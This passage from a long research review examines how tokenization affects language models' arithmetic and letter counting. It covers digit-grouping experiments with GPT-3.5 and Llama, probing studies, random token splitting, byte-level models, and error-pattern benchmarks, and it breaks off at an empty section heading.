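The results fit the conclusion better when the experiment was repeated with the digits in their normal order. The four best models of each kind all scored 100% if they wrote single digits, whether they read single digits or whole numbers. Those that wrote whole numbers averaged about 96% when they read single digits and 90% when they read whole numbers. For a network that reads and writes only whole numbers, reversing the digits just relabels the tokens, so the rise from 85% with reversed digits to 90% with normal order must come from chance or from the choice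 of models. Differences of a point or two in these results are therefore weak evidence.

### Which digits the network has worked out

The reason for expecting the answer's tokens to matter lies in the training formula, which has one term for each token. When the model writes 578 digit by digit, units first, the loss is

L = −log p(8) − log p(7 | 8) − log p(5 | 8, 7)

When it writes the number as one token, the loss is

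L = −log p(578)

A random guess at a three-digit answer has one chance in a thousand of being completely right, whether the number is one token or three. With separate digits, the model predicts each digit from ten options, and training scores each prediction separately. A model that has learned only to add the units is therefore rewarded for getting the last digit right. With whole-number tokens, a model that assigns most of its probability to 579 scores no better than one that assigns it to 12, if both are wrong.

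Baeumel and colleagues inferred that a network computes only what it needs for its next token. They tested this with probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer begins. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes recovered the units digit, which came first, but did little better than the 10% expected by chance on the tens and hundreds. In models that wrote the whole number at once, the probes recovered all three digits by the last layer. The tokens used in the question did not affect this pattern.

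In normal digit order, the model has to know whether the tens produce a carry before it can write the hundreds digit. The loss for that first token still doesn't reward the model for knowing the tens digit, but some information about it is now useful. The probes detected the change:

| Tokens in the question (answer in single digits) | Second digit of the answer, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
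|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The second digit is easier to recover than the third, as expected if the model looks ahead mainly to the next column. The same team had found this pattern in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. But the two rows differ widely, although both kinds of model write single digits and both solved the task perfectly. The question's tokens therefore seem to affect what a model computes in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they hardly matter. However, the network may hold a digit in a form that a probe misses.

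This work connects two explanations for wrong digits: that tokens hide the digits from the network, and that training rewards only the next token. The tokenizer determines what the next token is, so changing the tokens also changes the training task. Similarly, in the experiments on reversed facts, a model could generally produce only what training had required it to predict.

Small networks trained only on three-digit sums can't show how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama-3-8B also writes a three-digit sum as a single token, but it rarely got the hundreds digit wrong in earlier tests by Baeumel and colleagues. With enough parameters and training text, a model can evidently overcome the difficulty at this length. Commercial models also use the same tokens for reading and writing, so separating the effects of the two would require training new models. Baeumel and colleagues leave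 open what happens when later training scores whole solutions, or when a model can write intermediate steps before answering.

If the tokens define the task, comparing two models on arithmetic may mean comparing them on different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical or mathematical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers, and none of those treated the split as part of what the model had learned to produce. Another 83 compared models that write single digits with models that write longer groups, without mentioning the difference. A typical example would be a comparison of Qwen 2.5, which writes single digits, with Llama 3. Of the rest, 20 used models of only one kind and 6 included models whose tokenizers are secret. Baeumel and colleagues found the papers by words in their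 titles and classified them by hand. They claim that readers can't tell how much the tokens contributed to the results of the 83 comparisons, not that the comparisons are wrong.

### Splitting tokens at random during training

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) varied how text was split into tokens without changing the vocabulary. Their method runs the normal tokenizer, then picks tokens at random and replaces each with two shorter ones that spell the same text. The word "example" might be a single token in one passage and "exam" and "ple" in another. By default, the number of attempted splits is a tenth of the number of tokens. The network therefore trains on many splits of the same word and can learn what they have in common.

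In one experiment, researchers trained a 50-million-parameter model on addition. With GPT-2's normal tokens, accuracy rose slowly, as if the model were learning one example after another. With one token per character, the model soon became almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the question was tokenized any other way. With random splits, it became almost perfect however the question was tokenized. The experiment didn't test reading and writing separately, so it doesn't show whether single-digit tokens helped in the question or in the answer.

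The test on letters is better controlled. Sims and colleagues trained networks of the same design on web text, some with normal tokens and others with random splits, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way on word games, such as picking which of four words contains the most n's or which one ends in "ad". Every model received normal tokens during fine-tuning and testing. The networks that had seen random splits reached almost perfect accuracy, while those that had seen only normal tokens stayed far below that. This is close to the test that *bpe blues +* had proposed.

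The networks with random splits still scored almost perfectly when fine-tuning used only fragments of up to half a word's length and the test used longer ones. The other networks' scores, already low, dropped well below their earlier level. Random splits did not make results on standard language tests any worse.

Random splits can also help a model after its original training. After 30,000 training steps with normal tokens, the small model needed only 2,000 more with random splits to learn the games almost perfectly. GPT-2 improved substantially after 7,000 steps with random splits, but gained nothing from 7,000 more steps with normal tokens. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and the network and vocabulary stayed the same, so the splits are the likely cause. However, the models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and they needed practice on the games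 before their knowledge of letters became useful.

### Why spelling comes late in training

A network with fixed tokens can still learn how they are spelled, but ordinary text gives it few opportunities. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) compare spelling to common sense, because people rarely write down facts that every reader can see, such as the letters in a word. The vocabulary also stores many forms of each word, and the network has to learn how to spell each one. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) found 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation.

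Cosma and colleagues used an artificial language to measure how long models take to learn which letters each token contains. Each word is a random string of four, six or eight letters and has its own token, and the vocabulary ranges from 256 to 32,768 words. They trained small models on 19 tasks, none of which requires counting. Seven involve whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involve letters, such as deleting every r. When a task changes the letters of a word, the result is no longer in the vocabulary, so it appears as single letters. The model can gradually learn the spelling of each token from these results.

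Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed at zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. Cosma and colleagues recorded the step at which it passed 0.5%, which marks the beginning of learning and not mastery. They compared plain models with models that had an extra module, through which each token could attend to its own letters. These are the results for four-letter words:

| Parameters | Vocabulary | Plain model starts learning | With the letter module |
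|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,192 | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 10 million | 16,384 | not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The delay in the plain models follows a rule from the theory of random networks. If V is the number of words and K the number of letters in each, learning should begin after a number of steps proportional to √(V × K). Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay learning by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the table, the delay grows by a factor of 1.44 for the middle-sized model and 1.36 for the largest, both close to the prediction. Lubana and colleagues had developed the theory to explain how networks learn the properties of concepts. It describes a network that gains links between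 items and their properties until enough of them join up. This match suggests that learning which letters a token contains is much like learning any other set of facts.

Vocabularies have grown, to about 256,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 3, and larger vocabularies delay learning to spell. But networks have also grown, and larger networks learn to spell sooner. This helps explain why spelling improved with model size more than Branwen had expected rhyme to.

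The artificial language makes the problem easier than in practice, because its words are equally common and every example trains the model on one of the 19 tasks. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the plain 10-million-parameter model never learned the letter tasks, but the one with the module did. The module adds about a million parameters and a new path through the network, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the information the model receives. The extra parameters are unlikely to explain the difference, because a plain model needed 150 million parameters to start learning as early as a 10-million-parameter model with the module.

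The module changes only what the network reads, so its success suggests that access to the input matters more for letters than it did for the digits in the addition experiment. A network trained on addition sees each of its thousand numbers constantly and can soon learn their values, but a network may see a rare word thousands of times without any evidence of how to spell it.

### Adding the spelling to each token

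Rabe and colleagues supplied the letters more simply. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes its own list of learned values, called an embedding, and combined these with the embedding of each token:

e(token) = ½ × [e_token + (1/α) × Σ R(e_byte, i)]

The sum runs over the first 16 bytes of the token. R rotates the values for a byte by an amount that depends on its position i, so "raw" and "war" give different results. α keeps the two halves at a similar size. The rest of the network is unchanged and still outputs ordinary tokens.

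For each size, from 44 to 816 million parameters, they trained one network with the added spelling and one without, on the same text in the same order. The extra computation was negligible. This avoids the problem that Singh and Strouse pointed out, that a new tokenizer also changes how much text a network sees. The largest pair then answered 5,000 questions about words of four to ten letters, with three worked examples in each prompt:

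| Task | Normal embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

The score for counting more than doubled, so hidden letters are part of the problem. But even with the letters in its input, the network got only 27.4% of the counts right. It also has to learn to use the letters, and ordinary text gives a network of this size little training in that. Rabe and colleagues give no score for a fixed guess, such as always answering 1, so it is hard to judge how good 27.4% is. On the last task, both networks wrote the word forwards. Much larger commercial models still made mistakes on variants of the "strawberry" question in chats that the researchers collected in late 2025, though those models didn't use the new embeddings.

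The networks with added spelling also predicted ordinary text slightly better. Their loss fell from 2.912 to 2.897, an improvement that would otherwise take about 8% more computation. But most of this gain has little to do with spelling. When the researchers gave each token the spelling of another random token, the loss was still 2.901, so almost three quarters of the improvement remained. They didn't report how the networks with shuffled spellings did on the letter questions, so the improvement in text prediction and the gain in counting may have different causes.

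### Models that read and write bytes

A model can also work with bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which for English means single letters. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta describe a model that does this in three stages. A small network combines the bytes into groups called patches, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. A patch ends where the next byte is hard for a separate small model to predict, so predictable stretches of text form long patches.

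They trained a model of this kind and one with Llama 3's tokenizer, each with about eight billion parameters, on the same text and with the same amount of computation. Then they tested both on CUTE, a benchmark by Edman and colleagues that asks models to spell, compare and edit words. For reference, they included Llama 3.1, which has the same tokenizer and had trained on about 16 times as much text:

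| CUTE task | Tokens | Bytes | Llama 3.1 (tokens, more text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 1.1% | 99.9% | not given |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 0.0% | 55.9% | 0.0% |
| Substitute one letter for another | 0.4% | 48.7% | 1.2% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Choose the word closer in meaning | 65% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
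| Delete a word | 75.5% | 56.1% | 84.5% |
| All tasks | 27.5% | 54.1% | 20.0% |

Pagnoni and colleagues take the overall scores as evidence that models with tokens can't easily learn about letters from more text. Some of the individual scores make this doubtful. Llama 3.1 got 0% when choosing which of two words is closer in meaning, where guessing would give 50%. It must have answered in a form that the scoring rejected, and the same probably explains the zeros for whether a word contains a letter. The byte model's 55.9% on that question is close to guessing. Its large lead on word meaning also has nothing to do with letters. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might help the models with tokens.

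The results for spelling and substitution are harder to dismiss. But although the byte model spelled almost every word correctly, it was hardly better than the model it was compared with at deleting or inserting a letter. Like the networks with added spelling, it had access to the letters but hadn't learned every procedure that uses them. The two models also differ in architecture as well as in their units of text, so the comparison doesn't show that tokens cause the whole difference.

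### What it costs to give up tokens

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) state in *Bolmo* that a text is, on average, at least four times as long in bytes as in tokens. At four bytes per token, a standard network that processed each byte separately would need four times as many passes to write the same answer. Its attention mechanism compares pairs of positions, so the computation for attention would grow about sixteenfold for the same text.

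Grouping bytes into patches avoids most of this extra computation. In Pagnoni and colleagues' main byte model, a patch averages about 4.5 bytes, roughly the same as a Llama 3 token. The model averaged 61.1% across seven standard tests, against 60.0% for the tokenized model. Patches of eight bytes would almost halve the computation needed to run a model. But a version that started a new patch at each space, with about six bytes per patch, did worse than the tokenized model on five of the seven tests. The savings are also partly theoretical, because existing software is built around tokenizers and the researchers' code may run more slowly than the number of operations implies.

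According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used subword tokens in December 2025. They suspect the main reason is the pace of development. Researchers usually train a byte model from scratch and compare it with a tokenized model also trained from scratch. Meanwhile, companies keep improving the data and methods for tokenized models, and repeating that work for bytes would take a large investment.

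Converting a finished model to work with bytes takes less training than building one from scratch. Pagnoni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, but the converted model scored 66.6% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 83.4% for the original. Minixhofer and colleagues had more success with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. They kept its main network and added small networks that read and write bytes. They first trained the result to imitate the original, then trained all the parts together. This took 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of what a model's original training normally requires.

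The converted model, Bolmo, came close to Olmo 3 on standard tests and did much better on questions about letters. The better letter results are weak evidence about tokens, because Bolmo has about 4.5% more parameters and received additional training. An appendix headed "CUTE-Style Training Data" also suggests that some of the additional text resembled the test. Bolmo still makes some use of the old vocabulary, too. For each byte, the network also receives the embedding of the longest Olmo token that ends there. The researchers kept these embeddings because they improved performance for the same amount of computation.

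## Experiments that regroup the input of finished models

Only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 with another tokenizer, but outside researchers can still change how their questions divide into tokens. Companies that sell access to models usually accept only text, so researchers have to control the tokenization through what they type. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have no token that contains both a digit and a comma, so a comma inside a number always forces a split. With an open model, researchers can also feed in the tokens directly.

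A separator changes how the tokenizer splits the text, but it also makes the text longer and can make a number or a word look more or less familiar. The experiments therefore need controls that separate these effects from the effect of the split. In the experiments below, the models didn't run code, and they answered without a chain of thought except where noted.

### Commas in long sums

Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 ninety sums of two random numbers. Each number had seven to nine digits and so took three tokens. Every prompt contained eight solved sums in the same format. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they did. GPT-4 got 84.4% right without commas and 98.9% with them. The gap for GPT-3.5 was wider with one solved example instead of eight: 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them.

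Without commas, a model that adds 8302080 and 3529456 in groups has to rearrange 1183|153|6 into 118|315|36. With commas, the groups add up to 11|831|536, which needs no rearranging.

Branwen had worried that commas might help GPT-3 only because they made a sum look like carefully written text. To check this, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well with all of them, although few people write numbers like 8#302#080.

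Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the network another position to compute with. The researchers tested this in two ways. They put commas in the places where the tokenizer would have split the number anyway, and they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Two extra spaces on each side brought the whole prompt to 240 tokens, almost as many as the 247 it had with normal commas. Neither change produced the improvement:

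| Question as typed | Groups in the answer | Purpose | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8302080+3529456 | 118\|315\|36 | Normal input | 75.6% |
| 8,302,080+3,529,456 | 11\|831\|536 | Groups from the right | 97.8% |
| 8#302#080+3#529#456 | 11\|831\|536 | Same groups, unfamiliar format | Close to the result with commas |
| 830,208,0+352,945,6 | 118\|315\|36 | As many tokens as with commas, but groups from the left | No recovery, often worse than normal input |
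| Extra spaces around + and = | 118\|315\|36 | More tokens, no separators | No recovery |

The misplaced commas sometimes led GPT-3.5 to add zeros to the end of a number, as if the last group were incomplete. The fourth row therefore reflects both the extra tokens and the confusing format. The extra spaces are a cleaner control because they leave the numbers intact.

### Errors on the fourth digit

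Singh and Strouse then tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 sums, 100 for each of 13 combinations of number lengths. With digits grouped from the left, the model got 94% right when the answer was as long as the longer number, but only 8.25% when the answer was longer than both. These longer answers aren't hard in themselves, because the model missed only 25 of the 1,300 sums when commas grouped the digits from the right.

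How much commas help therefore depends on the mix of sums. If the digits were random, about 21 of the original ninety sums had an answer longer than both numbers. At the error rates from the larger test, GPT-3.5 should have got about 26% of that mix wrong, and it got 24.4% wrong.

The larger test also narrows the explanation based on misaligned groups. In 600 of the 900 sums whose answer was no longer than the longer number, the two numbers had different lengths, so their digit groups, counted from the left, didn't line up. The model made only 56 errors in all 900, so it got at least 90% of those 600 right. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned to add numbers with misaligned groups, but it failed when the answer's groups lined up with those of neither number.

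Apart from two unusable answers, every wrong answer to the 400 sums with longer answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse found this pattern surprising, but regrouping may explain it. In the example, the 3 at the end of 1183 is the fourth digit of the answer and has to move into the next token, 315. GPT-3.5 seems to get the digit wrong in that step.

The model's probabilities support this. For the second token of the answer, the model spread its probability almost evenly over ten tokens that differ only in their first digit (in the example, 015, 115, 215 and so on up to 915). When the model was wrong, the correct token was among its five most likely choices about half the time, as it would be with random guessing. The accuracy of 8.25% is also close to the 10% expected from guessing.

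The position of the carries in a sum affected accuracy more than their number, which had no visible effect. With either grouping, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. The correct token then had the second-highest probability. These errors fit the short lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues later found in other models.

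GPT-3.5's errors showed only a weak bias toward common tokens. When the model made a mistake with digits grouped from the left, the wrong token was more common than the right one 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sensitivity to probability that McCoy and colleagues described can therefore explain only a small part of these errors.

### Restating the problem, and later versions

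GPT-3.5 could also do the regrouping itself. Singh and Strouse left the question without commas but gave solved examples that first repeated the sum with commas, as in 3,790,206+6,739,555=10,529,761. The model did the same, and its accuracy rose almost to the level it reached when the question had commas. The improvement was much smaller when the examples put commas only in the answer. The model thus had to write out the regrouped numbers before it could use them.

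This result complicates the later claim by Baeumel and colleagues, based on tiny networks, that the tokens of the answer matter most.

Singh and Strouse tested five more versions of OpenAI's models. The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 benefited from commas as much as the first. The benefit was smaller for GPT-4's March version and much smaller for its June version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November. They suggest that larger models can better overcome the effect of their tokens, assuming that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published the sizes. The drop in benefit between GPT-4's March and June versions also suggests that something besides size matters, such as further training.

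### Newer tests with numbers

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment without separators. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally groups digits from the left. When they grouped the digits from the right instead, its accuracy on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The text itself didn't change, so the result removes most of the doubts about separators.

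Zheng and colleagues regrouped only the input, and they report that models generally answer in normal tokens even after unusual input. If Llama did so here, its answers were still grouped from the left, and those groups often didn't match the ones in the question. GPT-3.5 had done worse when it received groups from the right but had to answer in groups from the left. Matching the question to the answer may therefore explain only part of the benefit of grouping from the right. Lining up the two input numbers can't explain the rest, because both always had ten digits.

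Tests of newer commercial models are more limited. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats from different countries and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, without asking for a chain of thought. Some of these models did at least as well on numbers with commas in the usual places as on plain digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with any formatting. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so commas add text without changing the grouping, though Reddy and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole drop.

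Their results also show that an unfamiliar separator can lower accuracy. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the digits of 922,436.38 into the same groups if a thin space replaces the comma. Yet in a statistical analysis that pooled several models and prompts, the odds of a correct answer with thin spaces were only about 37% of the odds with commas. Swapping the comma and the decimal point, as in 922.436,38, lowered accuracy even more, but that format is also ambiguous, since a reader may take 4.359 for a number between four and five.

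The choice of separator had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's results. The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-3.5 was given eight solved sums in the same format. Reddy and colleagues found that two solved examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, while naming the separators in the prompt had almost no effect. Some of their prompts also required the answer in the same format as the question, so part of the failure may be due to formatting rather than arithmetic. Because naming the separators helped so little, explaining them in the prompt may not be enough to make them harmless. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes such an explanation, telling Olmo 3 that 1|2|3 means 123 before asking for a sum in that format.

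Long sums remained difficult in 2025 for large models that answered with little or no reasoning. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal reasoning. Qwen3 235B got 64.4% right without reasoning and 92.0% with it. Qwen3 splits numbers mostly into single digits, so misaligned digit groups can't be the only cause of wrong sums. In GPT-5, misalignment and close-carry errors together make up 62.9% of the mistakes that *AI-rithmetic* (2026) analyses. No known study has repeated the full set of controls from 2023 on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

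### Counting a's and b's

The corresponding experiment for letters separates the characters of a word or string. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string in four formats, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges two to four letters into a token. When spaces or commas separate the letters, each letter is in a different token, which may also include a space. When the letters are in quotation marks and separated by commas, each letter has a token to itself.

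GPT-4o mini either answered directly or followed instructions to go through the string and write down a running count. These are its scores for counting a's:

| Format | Direct, 10–20 letters | With steps, 10–20 letters | Direct, 30–40 letters | With steps, 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abbab | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a b | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a, b | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
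| "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, separating the letters helped little when the model answered directly, and counting step by step made the results for plain strings worse. Only step-by-step counting of separated letters worked well. To count step by step, the model must first spell out the string, which it can't do reliably from merged tokens. In one example, GPT-4o mini listed only 17 letters of a 20-letter string, leaving out one a and two b's. It correctly counted five a's in its own list, but the original string had six.

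The errors support the same conclusion. In plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini's wrong counts of the letter a were always too low, sometimes by a wide margin. With quotation marks, most wrong counts were one to three too low, which looks more like slips in counting.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at the task and followed the same pattern, except with quotation marks. When it counted a's step by step in strings of 30 to 40 letters, it scored 50.6% on plain strings, 76.1% with spaces, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that quotation marks made its chain of thought so long that it lost its place. If so, the separator that isolates letters most cleanly won't always give the highest accuracy, because it also lengthens the reasoning.

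Accuracy also depended on which letter the model had to count. In strings of 80 to 100 letters made up of z, b, r and e, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e only 51.9%. The quotation marks gave every letter its own token, so the way the strings were split can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the values a network learns for a common letter also carry other information that interferes with counting, but they didn't test this.

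### Counting letters in real words

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion about tokenization. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models, most with about seven to nine billion parameters, on 500 real words. The four tasks were counting a given letter, saying whether a string of letters occurs in the word, counting all the letters, and counting the distinct letters. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on counting a given letter, and the open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

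Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of each word. They also gave models the word as single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question unchanged. None of the separators helped every model, and the single-letter tokens gave results similar to or worse than those from normal tokens. They concluded that tokenization is not the reason for the failure.

The test words make this conclusion less secure. The letter in question occurred 1.22 times per word on average and always at least once, so the correct answer must have been 1 for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered 1 would have beaten all eight open models. Their low scores must partly have a cause other than not knowing the letters, such as a tendency to give a higher number when asked how many times a letter occurs, which showing a model the letters may not correct. Llama 3, for example,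 counted two a's in "confusable", which has one.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Xu and Ma rephrased the letter-counting question in five ways while keeping the test words the same. Llama 3's score ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%, and GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 93.4%. Since rephrasing can change a score that much, a small change after adding dashes is weak evidence about the effect of tokens.

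They rejected two other explanations. One was that models lack training on letters. To test this, they spelled out film reviews letter by letter and asked models whether each was positive or negative. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text. But this shows that models can get from letters to words, while counting the r's in "strawberry" requires getting from a word to its letters. The experiments on reversed facts give good reason not to assume that a model that can do one can do the other. The other explanation was that words with many different letters exceed a network's capacity for counting. Accuracy didn't depend clearly on the number of distinct letters, though it fell in words of more than about ten letters.

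Of the methods Xu and Ma tried, reasoning before answering helped most reliably, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all four tasks. The best results generally came from sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on letter counting raised its score on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but lowered its score for counting all the letters from 74.6% to 64.4%. Versions of the open models with extra training in mathematics or programming were no better at answering in words. When the researchers asked the programming models for Python code instead and ran it, the answers were correct.

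### Where the two letter studies disagree

The success of reasoning is weaker evidence against the tokenization explanation than Xu and Ma suggest, because reasoning can split a word into letters just as separators in the question do. When Llama 3 reasoned about "confusable", it first wrote c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and then found the single a. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it repeated a sum with commas. These results show that a model can know which letters its tokens contain, but it may still often fail to use this knowledge unless it writes the letters out.

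The two studies also tested different methods. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains when they combined separators with counting steps, while Xu and Ma tested separators without asking for reasoning. This difference doesn't explain the whole conflict, because separators also helped GPT-4o mini with direct answers on strings of 10 to 20 letters. The type of string probably matters too. Training gives a model little information about the spelling of the tokens in a random string such as "abbaab", so separators supply what is missing. The model may already have learned the spelling of a common word, in which case separators mainly replace a familiar word with an unfamiliar string.

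Zheng and colleagues' experiment is more comparable to Xu and Ma's because it also fed models single-letter tokens. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to count the most common letter in each of 1,001 words of five to ten letters. The tokenizer normally encodes each word as a single token, which hides its letters completely. Single-letter tokens raised accuracy modestly, from 66.5% to 73.5%. But on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, single-character tokens lowered the same model's score from 68.0% to 52.7%.

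Another of their tests suggests why the same change can help in one task and hurt in another. They showed Llama two words, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, although it could repeat 92% of the words in unusual tokens. Feeding in new tokens directly avoids the extra text that separators add, but the model still has trouble telling the input from misspelled text. When single letters fail to improve a score, this handicap may be cancelling out a real benefit. A gain is easier to interpret because the model achieves it despite the handicap.

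## Error patterns across thousands of words and sums

Researchers can also test trained models on thousands of ordinary words or sums, without changing how they are tokenized, and look at which ones the models get wrong. If tokenization causes the errors, they should be more common in words and sums that split awkwardly into tokens. Except where noted, the models in these studies answered without a chain of thought or code execution.

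### Repeated letters

In December 2024, Fu and colleagues drew 10,000 words at random from a list of about a third of a million and asked eight models how often each letter occurs in each word. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and six open models from Meta, Mistral and Google. The prompt asked only for the counts and included one solved example, "strawberry". An answer was marked wrong if the count for any letter was wrong. GPT-4o did best, with 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

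The researchers then measured the correlation between the errors and various properties of the words. A correlation of 0 means errors don't rise or fall with the property, and 1 means they rise in perfect step with it.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest and highest of eight models |
|---|---|
| Repeated letters (all letters minus distinct letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
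| Repeated letters, counting only letters found in more than one token | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |

The number of repeats in a word, meaning its total letters minus its distinct letters, predicted errors much better than the number of tokens did. "Unbelievable", for example, has 12 letters but only 8 distinct ones, so it has 4 repeats. When a letter occurred more than once, the error rate rose sharply in every model, and most of the wrong counts were too low. Most models rarely reported a letter that wasn't in the word, so they evidently had better information about which letters a word contains than about how many of each there are.

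Fu and colleagues also looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The error rate was similar whether both occurrences were in the same token or in different ones, so they concluded that the main problem is counting rather than tokenization.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the two cases require different things. Both r's of "berry" are in one token, so the model doesn't need to add, but it must have learned that the token contains two r's. If it hasn't, tokenization has hidden the information it needs. When two tokens contain one r each, the model has to add one and one. The error rates could be similar because these difficulties happen to be about equally large. Fu and colleagues also suggest that a model may have learned to favour answers of zero or one, because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. That tendency could produce similar error rates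 in both cases, and McCoy and colleagues' account of likely answers would predict it.

Some of the token counts may also be wrong. The solved example in the prompt puts a space before the word, which can change how the word is split into tokens, as it does for "unbelievable" in GPT-4's tokenizer. If Fu and colleagues counted tokens without that space, some of their counts don't match what the models received, which would tend to weaken the correlation.

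### Finding a letter's position

Uzan and Pinter (2026) built a much larger test, *CHARBENCH*, from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, balanced by length so that long and rare words wouldn't distort the results. Two of its tasks involve counting and two involve finding a letter's position. They tested seven non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024, leaving out models whose tokenizers are secret. The correlations below are with correct answers, averaged over the seven models, so a negative number means that accuracy falls as the measured property increases.

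| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy | Correlation with number of tokens | Correlation with length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.05 | not applicable |
| Count the distinct letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.14 | not applicable |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.04 | −0.15 |
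| All four tasks | 50.3% | 70.7% | | |

The "strawberry" question is the easiest of the four kinds. Accuracy on it barely depended on the number of tokens but tended to fall as the correct count rose (average correlation −0.31). This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding on repeated letters.

For finding positions, the length of the token that holds the letter does matter. A longer token has more places where the letter could be, and the model has to have learned the right one. Of the six properties that Uzan and Pinter measured, this length was the best predictor for GPT-4o, with correlations of −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions. Some of the effect may come from word length, since a token can't be longer than its word, but word length had weaker correlations of −0.14 and −0.18.

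The effect is still small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether an answer is right. For the weaker models, other factors mattered more. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were much better at finding a letter's last position when that position was near the end of the word. Models tended to give positions too high on this task, and a guess near the end is often right in these cases.

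Uzan and Pinter also compared which questions different models got wrong. The models' errors hardly overlapped for counting a letter, but they overlapped substantially for the last position, except for GPT-4o's. Uzan and Pinter take the greater overlap as a sign of more consistent failures. They measured overlap as the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number that either got wrong, and this ratio rises with the error rate even if the errors are unrelated. The average error rate was 23% for counting and 68% for the last position. Two models that missed questions at random would have an overlap of 13% at the first rate and 52% at the second, so the difference in overlap may be weak evidence about the causes of the errors.

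### Why a weak correlation doesn't clear tokenization

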